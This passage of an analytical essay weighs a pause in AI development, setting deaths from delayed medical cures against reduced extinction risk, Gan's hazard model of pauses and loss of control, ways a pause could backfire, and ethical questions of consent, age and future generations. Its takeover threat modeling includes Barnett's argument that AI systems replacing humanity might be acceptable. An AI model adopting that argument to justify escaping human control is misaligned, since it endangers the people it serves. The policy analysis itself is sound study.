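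Supporters of an exemption can point out that some of AI's clearest successes in medicine and biology came from specialized systems. AlphaFold predicts protein structures and does little else, and the Swedish screening software reads scans. According to Dogum, Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in November 2026 to develop its specialized drug-design engine and take its drugs towards clinical trials. "We don't need a universal causal model in order to make medicines," writes Koller, who recommends models that each cover one part of human biology well.

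The main reply is that general systems would bring the largest gains. Amodei calls AlphaFold "a narrow tool in a narrow domain", though he considers it proof that AI can beat human scientists at an important problem. His tenfold speedup assumes an AI that can do nearly everything a biologist does, which requires the general skills of reading the literature, planning, writing code and running a laboratory. Matthew Barnett's argument about MRI scanners supports the same conclusion, since medicine draws on industries that no medical program would have developed.

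The AI companies are investing as if they agree. Anthropic reportedly paid about $400 million in April 2026 for Coefficient Bio, a biotech start-up, and has since bought a small company whose muscular dystrophy projects became Anthropic's first in-house drug programs. OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio in October as part of a plan for AI agents that connect scientific findings with studies and decisions about drug development. These investments reflect what the companies expect, or what they want shareholders to expect. The projects have not yet produced an approved drug, and Isomorphic's drugs haven't reached trials, so it is too early to tell which approach is better.

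A general virtual biologist would also be hard to exempt safely from a halt. An AI that can design experiments and direct laboratory robots to develop a cure could also use them to develop a weapon. Anthropic blocked most biology questions on Fable 5 because it feared this kind of misuse. An exemption broad enough to preserve the largest medical gains would therefore allow some of the abilities the halt was meant to stop.

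Governments could also reduce the loss by using a pause to collect the data that AI lacks. The investor Robert Nelsen told Primack and Rychlewski that AI will fundamentally disrupt the drug industry once researchers have more data on cells and populations, along with regulatory reform and eventually quantum computing. Companies have little reason to pay for much of this data themselves. Shaywitz explains that a firm that validates a new biomarker also helps its competitors, whereas a firm that invents a drug can keep most of the profit. He suggests that public funders and disease foundations could pay for the work instead.

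Such spending would raise v0, the speed of medical progress during the pause. Suppose advanced AI would make research ten times as fast as normal, and existing tools would make it twice as fast. With s at 30%, a half-year pause would then lead to about 7.4 million additional deaths. If better data and faster trials raised v0 to four times the normal rate, that number would fall to about 5.6 million. That would be a large improvement to achieve in six months, but a pause of several years would leave more time for it.

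## How much danger a slowdown would remove, and what it might cause

If a slowdown leaves AI as dangerous as before, patients will have died waiting for cures without any gain in safety. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) names three things that make advanced AI less dangerous: developers' ability to build it safely, their ability to tell how risky it is, and their ability to hold back when necessary. Holding back helps mostly by giving people time to improve the other two.

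### What one percentage point is worth

About 8.2 billion people are alive, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. This is an average over possible futures, and in each of them AI either kills everyone or doesn't.

A similar calculation arose when some physicists feared that a new American particle collider, RHIC, might start a chain reaction that consumed the Earth. *Ronak_Mehta's Shortform* (2025) recounts that a reassuring estimate put the probability below 2 in 100 million. Adrian Kent pointed out that this could still mean 120 expected deaths.

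By the same arithmetic, a half-year delay that led to 9.3 million deaths would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.11 percentage points. But a slowdown that raised the risk by 0.1 percentage points would add about eight million expected deaths to the deaths among patients.

### How a pause can add danger

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modeled how pauses and slowdowns change the risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI more capable, and doing safety research. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work.

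Danger comes from two sources. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable model, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. The hazard at any moment is

λ = (h + k·v) · e^(−S)

where:

- λ is the rate at which catastrophe threatens, per month.
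- h is the state hazard of the current model.
- k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained.
- v is the speed at which capability is rising.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to it halves the danger.

A pause sets v to zero, which removes the step hazard while it lasts. But the company still has to take the same steps afterwards, so the pause only postpones that danger. Meanwhile, the current model stays in use and adds state hazard every month. If researchers learn nothing during the pause, S stays the same and the pause increases the total danger.

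If they do learn something, the knowledge protects people from every later model. For a short pause, the danger removed per month is roughly

m·A − w

where m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of standing still for a month.

Gan took the numbers from an example by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Strict regulation, which Gan treats as a one-year pause at the start, cuts the risk to 40%. For a pause to achieve this, safety research must remove 8.3% of the remaining danger every month. The first month of waiting then does about 50 times as much good as harm. The advantage shrinks, and after month 15.9 another month of waiting does more harm than good. By then the model in use is very dangerous, and there is less future danger for new knowledge to prevent.

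Gan started from the judgment that a one-year pause would cut the risk to 40% and worked out how productive safety research would have to be for that to happen, so these figures are not evidence that a pause would work that well. Gan says nobody has measured this productivity.

The formula can still show how wrong the judgment would have to be for a pause to do more harm than good. Suppose the risk is 10% instead of 75%, and that loss of control would kill everyone. If research removed 8.3% of the danger a month, a one-year pause at the start would cut the risk to about 4%. At a tenth of that rate, the pause would prevent about as many deaths as it caused, assuming that AI would otherwise have saved everyone who died during the year. If research achieved nothing, the pause would raise the risk by about 0.2 percentage points, or 16 million expected deaths, in addition to the deaths of patients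 whom AI would have saved that year.

### What growing compute changes

That calculation assumes that the company will resume with only the compute it had when it paused. In Gan's scenario compute doubles every six months, so after a year's pause the company has four times as much. It then moves through the later stages faster, and each dangerous model is in use for less time before the period ends.

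This can make a pause worthwhile even if researchers learn nothing during it. In the scenario with a 75% risk, such a pause lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points if it lasts one year and comes at the start. Waiting with a weak model adds little danger, and moving faster past the strong models later removes about seven times as much danger as the wait adds. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the model in use during the wait is so dangerous that the pause raises the total risk.

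The result is fragile because it assumes that a big jump in capability is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. If people need time to notice and fix problems after each step, catching up quickly after a pause could do more harm than the pause prevented. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the period, at which point an AI that people still control might help make its successors safe.

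Slowing down can be worse than stopping, because a company that develops more slowly spends longer at every level of capability, including the most dangerous ones. One of the rules Gan tests cuts the share of compute for capability research from 50% to 7.7%. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the risk of losing control by 5.4 percentage points. If loss of control killed everyone, that would mean about 440 million expected deaths, far more than the number of patients who would die in a year's delay.

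Another rule, which makes researchers use AI models that are 21 months old, raises the risk by 16.8 points if safety research achieves nothing. The waiting period in Amodei's proposed law is a much milder version of this rule. Across ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, the effect of the 21-month rule ranged from a 12-point rise in risk to a 36-point fall. An early pause that moved research compute into safety work lowered the risk under all ten, by 21 to 68 points.

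### Pausing early or late

Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the real system to study, which is a reason to save the pause for later. Gan tested this by letting safety research become three times as productive by the end of the period, and by letting half of the early knowledge become useless for later models. The table shows the risk left after a one-year pause if the initial risk is 75%.

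| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both changes happen together, and even then it lowers the risk by only three more points. Under these assumptions, pausing at a slightly wrong time is a much smaller mistake than not pausing at all. But a pause that comes too late can't remove the risk people have already faced.

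Gan examines two promises that a government might want to make: to cap the risk in any month, and to limit how late each advance comes so that a rival country can't overtake it. In Gan's scenario, the cap is about 5% a month and each advance can be at most a year late. Without any safety knowledge, just keeping the final model in use would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Reducing the danger that much would take at least 17 months, even if all compute went to safety research. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

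Under one policy, the company spends a year on safety research alone, then repeats the development it would have done anyway, using its larger stock of compute. This works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level, and even at 69% it leaves a risk of 8%. The policy gives customers nothing for 30 months and reduces the value of AI services over five years by 13%. Gan doesn't estimate how many patients would die because of the lost services.

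### Time or stronger models

Most of the evidence from 2026 on whether safety researchers need more time or better models to study comes from incidents and expert opinion. The attack on Hugging Face supports Amodei's view that current models are worth studying, because it revealed problems that researchers could not have found in weaker models. The attack doesn't show how quickly researchers can solve those problems.

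The earlier history also suggests that safety researchers achieve little during years when they have no good models to study. Before 2020, people who worried about superintelligence had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they mostly did theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute led that work for years and has since concluded that the work failed.

However, researchers in a pause today would keep their current models, and they would have useful work to do until they had learned most of what they could from them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a large difference. Lifland doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe, even with help from AI, and calls the companies' plans for such help "nebulous". If Lifland is right, a short pause could still reduce the risk by several percentage points, but most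 of the danger would remain.

Researchers could test part of this disagreement by developing safety methods on one generation of models and recording how well they work on the next. An early pause is valuable if most of the methods keep working; otherwise, it makes more sense to save the pause for later models.

### How a pause could backfire

In Gan's model everyone obeys the rules. Bostrom's 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire mostly concern politics. They fall into six groups:

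| Problem | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Timing | The pause comes too early, seems pointless, and makes people unwilling to pause again. Or governments ignore the warnings, nothing terrible happens, and the people who gave them lose credibility. |
| Evasion | Work continues in secret, in less careful companies or in less cooperative countries. Parties to a treaty cheat or accuse one another of cheating. |
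| Military exemption | Development moves from civilian companies to the military, with more emphasis on weapons and less public oversight. |
| Stored-up compute | Chips and algorithms keep improving, and AI advances explosively when the pause ends. |
| Side effects | Paperwork replaces real safety work, a recession makes people more hostile to one another, enforcement gives governments too much power, or AI companies close ranks against their critics. |
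| Permanence | A brief moratorium turns into a ban that nobody lifts. |

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these is. He also mentions that a failed campaign might do some good, for example by attracting money for safety research.

The open letter of March 2023 did not stop any training, and no catastrophe followed. Three years later the heads of the largest AI companies were calling for a slower pace, so the early warning did not discredit the idea for long. An actual pause that seemed pointless might do more lasting damage, because companies would have lost money on it. But a first pause could also leave behind inspectors and agreements that would make a second one easier.

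Evasion is a more serious problem. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. To limit the loss, Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that one company stop work on capability, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume training if its pause doesn't persuade others to follow. If the attempt fails, the company will have lost some of its lead but gained some safety research.

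Irving admits a weakness in conditional pauses. A company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were pausing too, and companies seldom act on such evidence. Governments could check more easily, since training a leading model takes many chips. But Gan notes that inspectors would find it harder to tell whether a company is using its chips for safety research or to make its models more capable.

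A military exemption could defeat the purpose of a pause, since a dangerous model is no safer in an army's hands. Biology provides a discouraging precedent. In the mid-1970s, while Western biologists were debating how to make gene splicing safe, the Soviet Union set up a secret organization called Biopreparat. It later used gene splicing to develop biological weapons, even though the Soviet Union had signed a treaty against them in 1972.

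Stored-up compute can shorten the most dangerous period, as Gan's scenario shows, but it can also add danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that when powerful hardware becomes cheap, more groups can afford to build superintelligence, including some with no money for a safety team. More competitors would also make racing worse and inspection harder. A pause on training that let chip production continue would therefore become more dangerous the longer it lasted. Limits on chips would reduce the problem but make it harder to resume training.

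### Other dangers during the wait

A safe superintelligence could protect humanity from other threats to its survival, so delaying it leaves people exposed to those threats for longer. McAleese compares this added risk with the risk a slowdown would remove, using estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) over a century at 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes combined, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change.

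Together these dangers add about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year. McAleese guesses that a year of safety research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point, over 300 times the amount these dangers add. He writes that if these were the only other threats, humanity could wait a thousand years for superintelligence without adding much risk.

New technologies are a much greater threat. Ord puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for dangers nobody has foreseen, and 1 in 50 for other human-made ones. Together these come to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. If we build superintelligence first, AI might be the only one of these dangers we have to face without its help.

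Spread evenly over a century, the 8% risk from other dangers is about 0.08 percentage points a year, or nearly seven million expected deaths. That is only a twelfth of the one point that McAleese expects a year of safety research to remove. His figure is a rough estimate, based on the assumptions that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and that solving the problem would take about 50 years. If safety research removed only a tenth of a point a year, the other dangers would cancel most of the benefit.

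AI can also increase the other dangers, as Anthropic feared when it blocked biology questions on Fable 5. A pause would delay AI that could defend against engineered diseases, but also models that could help people create them. McAleese suggests slowing all the dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, and acknowledges this would be hard to coordinate.

### Would development start again?

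Even Yudkowsky and Soares write on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that never building superintelligence would be "a great tragedy". The dispute is about whether a pause could accidentally prevent superintelligence from ever being built.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by wolajacy (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period in which money and interest dry up. In wolajacy's account, AI advances because computer chips improve steadily, a trend known as Moore's law, and because investors spend more every year. Much of the recent progress came from the spending, which depends on momentum and the mood of the market. A pause would break that momentum and leave only the slow improvement in chips.

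In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that the risk of a very long halt is low, because people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. She suspects that these people trust themselves to make good decisions, but not their future selves or a future society.

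The argument about investment gives more reason to think a pause could last much longer than anyone intended than to think it would be permanent. Suppose a crash left developers with a hundredth of their present budgets, and computing power per dollar doubled every two years. They could afford today's training runs again after about 13 years, and they would still have their current methods and models. If a pause stopped only the training of stronger models, companies could also keep selling existing ones, so their income wouldn't disappear.

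Even a 13-year stall would be very harmful. If AI would eventually prevent 30% of deaths, a half-year pause with a 10% chance of leading to such a stall would cause about 33 million expected deaths, compared with 9.3 million if there were no chance of a stall. To break even, the pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.11. That difference would hardly matter to someone who expects the pause to remove several points of risk, but it would matter a great deal to someone who puts the whole risk below half a percent.

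The fear that a pause would cause a long stall also conflicts with the fear that unused compute would build up during it. If investors abandon AI, companies will buy far fewer chips, so less unused compute will be available when the pause ends. If companies keep buying chips throughout the pause, they will be able to resume quickly. Both problems could occur to some degree, but a critic can't assume the worst case of both for the same pause.

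The gene-splicing moratorium is the best precedent for a pause that ended on time. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as adding genes for antibiotic resistance to bacteria that didn't have them. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab. The American government issued guidelines in 1976, and by 1982 patients could get insulin made by modified bacteria.

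The moratorium ended after seven months largely because the people who asked for it wanted to get back to work. They had also planned a meeting to decide what should happen next, and they had practical precautions to agree on, such as using weakened bacteria. AI developers would be at least as eager to resume, but they have no comparable precaution that most experts trust.

Other restrictions have lasted for decades. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, and no president ordered the aviation regulator to repeal the ban until June 2025. Supersonic airliners burned a lot of fuel, so few airlines had a strong reason to fight for them. The long gap in American reactor construction is another example, though high costs and weak demand helped prolong it. Demand for AI is much stronger, and a government that feared falling behind a rival would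 have another reason to lift a ban.

The flight ban had no end date, so it stayed in force until someone in power made the effort to remove it. The six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have ended unless governments extended it. But the prohibition on superintelligence proposed in 2025 could last for decades if a large minority of scientists remained doubtful.

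## Whose lives count, and who may take the risk

People could agree on how many patients a slowdown would kill and how much danger it would remove, and still disagree about whether to slow down. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence is worthwhile at any risk of extinction below 97%. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask a similar question and put the limit at 0.28%. Each figure is the highest risk worth accepting for the possible gains, not a forecast, and the two models value those gains very differently.

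### A richer life

Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between two futures. In one, AI never takes over the economy, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over and either kills everyone at once or makes consumption grow by 30% a year forever. The second future doesn't lengthen anyone's life, so the only possible gain from taking the risk is greater wealth.

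The planner values extra wealth less and less as people get richer, according to a standard formula:

u(C) = (C^(1 − θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here u is a person's welfare, C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When θ is above 1, welfare cannot exceed a fixed limit, however wealthy the person becomes.

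Growiec and Prettner consider a θ of 1.5 realistic. At that value, people today already have about 99.5% of the highest possible welfare. Unlimited wealth would add less than half a percent, so it is worth almost no risk of death, and the acceptable risk limit is 0.28%. With θ at 1, welfare has no ceiling and the limit rises to 45%. With θ at 2, it falls to about 0.001%.

The 99.5% figure depends on a questionable input. The published limits imply that the model sets today's consumption at about 47,000 times the survival minimum, as if someone who now consumes $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. This ratio also implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, far more than people's behavior suggests.

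### A longer life

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2023), starts from estimates of how Americans value their lives. They value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption to them.

Jones supposes that AI would raise economic growth from 2% a year to 10%, and asks how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking for it. He then supposes that AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. His γ plays the same role as θ.

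| How fast extra consumption loses value | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the middle row, where γ is 2, an average American today has six-sevenths of the highest possible welfare. Even infinite wealth could add only the last seventh, and ordinary growth would supply part of that anyway, so the limit is 7.1%.

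This ceiling doesn't apply to extra years of life, because a person's hundred-and-fiftieth year can be as good as the fiftieth. Jones says that longer lives and the risk of extinction are "in the same units". In his model, halving the death rate would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody became any richer.

Either of Jones's assumptions greatly changes Growiec and Prettner's result. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, their formula gives a limit of about 16%. With their own value of life, the limit is about 17% if AI lowers the yearly death rate by half a percentage point. They acknowledge that AI might reduce other dangers, which would favor taking the risk, but say it might also make those dangers worse.

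Bostrom's limit is higher still because he assumes a much longer life and that extra years lose value slowly, if at all. Allowing for caution, at the middle value he takes from health economics, would lower the limit only to 93%. The table lists the main results in order. The second, fourth and fifth rows are calculations from the published formulas.

| Model | Assumption | Highest acceptable risk |
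|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1,400 more years instead of 40 | 97% |
| Bostrom | The same, with moderate caution | 93% |
| Jones, γ = 2 | Faster growth and half the death rate | 29% |
| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 1.5 | Death rate falls by half a point | 17% |
| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 1.5 | A year of life is worth six years of consumption | 16% |
| Jones, γ = 2 | Faster growth only | 4.9% |
| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 1.5 | As published | 0.28% |

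Someone who expects AI to cure aging should therefore accept far more risk than someone who expects it only to make people rich. But every figure in the table compares building advanced AI with never building it, so none of them rules out waiting.

Growiec and Prettner's own results illustrate this. With θ at 1, their planner would accept a 45% risk of extinction rather than do without advanced AI, but would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk. At 30% growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so the sacrifice sets people back about seven years, which is a small loss compared with a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

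### People who may never be born

Growiec and Prettner's limit is so low even though they give distant generations little weight. They discount welfare by 3% a year, so people living two centuries from now count for less than 0.3% as much as people today. Their planner would even accept certain extinction, as long as it came at least 196 years after AI took over.

Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* gives future people much more weight. It first argues for haste, because stars are burning energy that could support enormous numbers of people, and every year before humanity settles other star systems wastes an astronomical number of possible lives. But those resources will last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny fraction of them, while extinction would waste them all. If the future could last a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one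 percentage point would justify a delay of about ten million years, or one percent of that time.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström quotes a similar claim from a 2013 paper by Bostrom, that cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Counting only people now alive, the same cut would save 82 lives on average.

On the impersonal view, the patients who die waiting hardly affect the decision. Lowering the risk by less than a tenth of a millionth of a point would be enough to justify a half-year delay that led to 9.3 million deaths. Raising the risk by that much would make the delay just as wrong, so on this view the ways a pause could backfire matter far more than the number of cures it would postpone.

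Even so, the impersonal view doesn't justify waiting forever, because something else could wipe out humanity in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs this danger against the benefits of more safety work. The calculation resembles the one for existing people, except that the yearly chance of extinction from other causes replaces the yearly chance that a person dies.

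By Toby Ord's estimates, the risk from those other causes is roughly 0.08% a year. Suppose AI's starting risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting is then worthwhile for about 31 years, until the risk is below 1%. If we count only existing people and use the actual death rate, waiting is worthwhile for about 11 years, until the risk is about 6%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

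Counting future people can also raise the acceptable risk. When Jones gives the future more weight and assumes AI halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation lives longer too. That result again depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If people can wait for a safer system, later generations will still get the longer lives, and only those who die during the wait will miss out.

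### If AI inherited the future

Barnett thinks an AI takeover would be a disaster for everyone now alive. But he doubts it would leave the future empty, as an asteroid would, because the AI systems that replaced humanity might have good lives of their own. He argues that each human generation already dies and leaves the world to successors, so a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible needs a reason to care whether those successors are human.

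Supporters of delay could answer that AI systems might not be conscious, or might pursue goals that produce little happiness. Barnett accepts that either answer could work but says people seldom offer evidence for it. One critic told him that AI would probably not care about what humans do. Barnett replied that humans don't share a single set of values, and asked why "our values" should be the standard.

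His reply removes the impersonal case for delay only if a future run by AI would be almost exactly as good, on average, as one run by people. If the AI future were 90% as good, a one-percentage-point cut in risk would still justify a delay of a million years. For the justified delay to fall to ten years, the two futures could differ in value by no more than one part in a million.

Barnett thinks we know too little to favor either future. But on the impersonal view, even a slight preference for one outweighs the interests of all the patients and victims of a catastrophe. Anyone who finds it absurd for so much to depend on a guess about machine consciousness has a reason to give the interests of living people some independent weight.

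### Counting only the living

The person-affecting view also has an awkward implication. If everyone became infertile but lived out a happy life, humanity would end without any existing person dying sooner, so the view would not count this as a catastrophe. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one critic said that almost any politician would call it one. The critic also objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of becoming immortal.

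Bostrom replied that governments act much more as if they served their present citizens than everyone who might ever live. They spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on comforts for people today, and they leave large debts to their successors. He is probably right, but this shows only that governments give future people less weight than present people, and the critic never claimed that governments weigh them equally.

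Häggström also complains that Bostrom's paper often states its conclusions without the condition "if only existing people count". He finds Bostrom's disclaimers inadequate and holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis now while postponing the one that includes future generations.

Most people probably hold some mixture of the two views. If the two are simply added together, the impersonal view would determine the answer even with a weight of 1%, because its numbers are so large. Bostrom's "moral parliament" avoids this by giving each theory a limited share of the votes. Someone who gave both views substantial weight would probably wait longer than 11 years in the example above, but might stop well short of 31.

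### Is blocking a cure a harm?

Ethicists often distinguish between harming someone and failing to help. If the distinction matters, counting deaths on each side isn't enough.

One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper wrote that anyone who stopped a cure for his cancer from being developed in time would have harmed him. Another disagreed, arguing that a patient can sue a factory whose chemicals caused the cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before he would have found the cure or an agency that turned down the grant. The first participant replied that a gunman who prevents a life-saving operation by threatening the surgeon plainly harms the patient, and that a government that uses force to stop AI companies does the same.

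His opponent agreed about the gunman but not about the reason. A surgeon who walks away in the middle of an operation also harms the patient, without using force. Forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist but does not wrong everyone who might have benefited from later discoveries. The difference seems to be that the patient on the table already has a claim to the surgeon's help, while nobody has such a claim to a cure that doesn't exist yet.

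The deaths matter just as much under this argument. The opponent conceded that someone who dies of a disease has suffered a harm, and denied only that the regulator is responsible for it. A policy decision may depend more on how many people die than on who is to blame. But Andreessen's charge that blocking life-saving AI is "a form of murder" is about blame, so whether the regulator is responsible matters a great deal to it.

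The gunman knows that his victim will die and has no good reason to act, whereas a government that slows AI would be trying to prevent deaths. A closer comparison is a hospital where the surgeon's equipment might explode and kill everyone in the building. If police officers halt the operation until an engineer has checked the equipment, the patient may die, but that would not make the officers murderers. If they ignored good evidence that the equipment was safe, their offense would be something more like negligence.

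Andreessen's charge therefore fails as he states it, because it covers any slowdown, whatever the reason or evidence for it. A weaker charge can still be fair, that officials who carelessly restrict a useful technology bear some responsibility for the people who die without it. The Philippine court's ban on Golden Rice is closer to the gunman case than a pause in AI would be, because farmers were already growing the crop and several regulators had found it safe to eat.

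The distinction between harming and failing to help also applies differently to companies and governments. A company that launches a deadly system kills people, while one that holds back only fails to help them. If killing is worse, the company should be more cautious than it would be if it only counted lives. A government is in nearly the opposite position, because it interferes when it bans AI and only fails to protect people when it allows a dangerous launch. But protecting people from one another is one of a government's main duties, so it can't excuse a catastrophe by saying that somebody else built the system.

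Another critic of Bostrom's paper tested the 97% limit with a thought experiment. Bostrom notes that his catastrophe probability can also stand for the share of people who would die. Under the simplest model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, but a 97% chance that everyone dies is arguably worse, since it would probably leave no one to continue the human race.

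Bostrom answered that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen at random may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that such killing would make the lives of the survivors and the dead extremely unequal. Jones's model has the same feature. He concedes that many people see a 10% chance of extinction as worse than the death of 10% of the population, and that this could justify stricter limits than his.

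### Consent

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery, and surgeons normally need the patient's consent. Häggström argues that whoever launches superintelligence needs humanity's informed consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable requirement for the most momentous action in history, but he doesn't demand that everyone agree, since that would amount to a ban. He says that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and that the omission suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset".

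Häggström also doubts that people want what Bostrom's models assume. If people were asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of AI killing everyone in 2030 in return for a thousand years of life, he expects most would think the question was crazy. He cites no survey, and people's first reaction to a strange offer isn't always their considered view. But uncertainty about what people want is a reason to ask them instead of calculating the answer for them.

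A reader had raised a similar objection in the online discussion, saying that Bostrom's analysis hands the patient's decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final choice, and that working out the risks can inform it. He thought one could study the consequences of each option without settling who ought to decide. He also expected the real decision to come from a process that was neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the practical question was how people could improve it.

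That is a good defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle whether a company may launch at a 5% risk when most of the people the launch might kill would refuse.

People who are dying could object that nobody asked for their consent to a delay. If consent matters because the decision could cost people their lives, it matters for the dying too. Still, a dying patient can agree to take an experimental drug because the danger falls mainly on that patient, and can't accept a risk on behalf of everyone else. Wanting to be cured doesn't normally give anyone the right to put strangers in danger.

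Still, the patients' objection exposes a problem with Häggström's proposal. If 40% of the world wanted to launch, 40% wanted to wait, and the rest were unsure, a rule that requires a majority for launching but not for waiting would mean waiting, possibly for decades. Häggström would have to explain why waiting should be the default when it also kills people. His best answer may be that a decision to wait can be reversed later, though not for those who have died in the meantime.

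Informed consent would also be hard to obtain. Children can't give it, and many adults live under governments that don't hold free elections. Voters would need to know the risk, but experts' estimates range from well under 1% to near certainty. Existing institutions could partly meet the demand for consent. Elected legislatures already decide how much risk factories and power plants may impose on their neighbors, though no elected body represents everyone superintelligence might kill.

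Without such a process, a few people will decide for everyone. Growiec and Prettner expect them to be political leaders and the heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk. Some would also gain profit or glory from a successful launch. Binder points out that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than is best for humanity. Better safety techniques might then encourage them to launch sooner, which could cancel some of the benefit.

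Rich and poor people also have different interests. In Jones's first model, another year of AI-driven growth is worthwhile if

δ · v < g

where δ is the chance that AI destroys humanity during the year, v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and g is the growth. With g at 10% and γ at 2, an average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7%. Someone who consumes half as much should accept 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much only 0.8%. The heads of AI companies are very rich, so by this reasoning they should be among the most cautious people in the world. If they aren't, either they expect to gain something besides consumption or they judge the risk to be low.

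### The old and the young

Age divides people even more sharply than wealth, because it largely determines who will survive a delay. Suppose launching AI has a 20% chance of causing catastrophe, and a successful launch would end death from disease and old age. An 85-year-old in a rich country has roughly a one-in-ten chance of dying within a year. Waiting a year is in that person's interest only if it lowers the risk from AI by about nine percentage points. For a healthy 20-year-old, a reduction of 0.06 percentage points is enough.

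A majority vote could therefore go against the policy that saves the most lives. If a year's delay lowered the risk by 0.3 percentage points, it would prevent about 25 million expected deaths from AI, but about 50 million people would die who could have survived an immediate launch. Yet the delay would be in the interest of nearly everyone under about 50 in a rich country, and most of the world's people are younger than that. If everyone voted selfishly, the young would choose to wait, and most of those who died as a result would be old.

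Whether that would be unfair depends on who counts as worse off. One view gives priority to people with the fewest years left, which favors the old. According to the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, an 85-year-old has already had a full share of life and a child has not, so the child's safety should come first. Bostrom points out that if it became normal to live to 500, a fair share would presumably grow too, and someone who died at 85 would have missed most of it.

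Bostrom tests these views with two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He thinks their claims to it are equal, or that the 20-year-old's is slightly stronger, and concludes that having lived longer doesn't weaken a person's claim. But both would have the same total lifespan without the treatment, so the example doesn't show how to choose between a child who might die at 10 and someone who has already reached 85.

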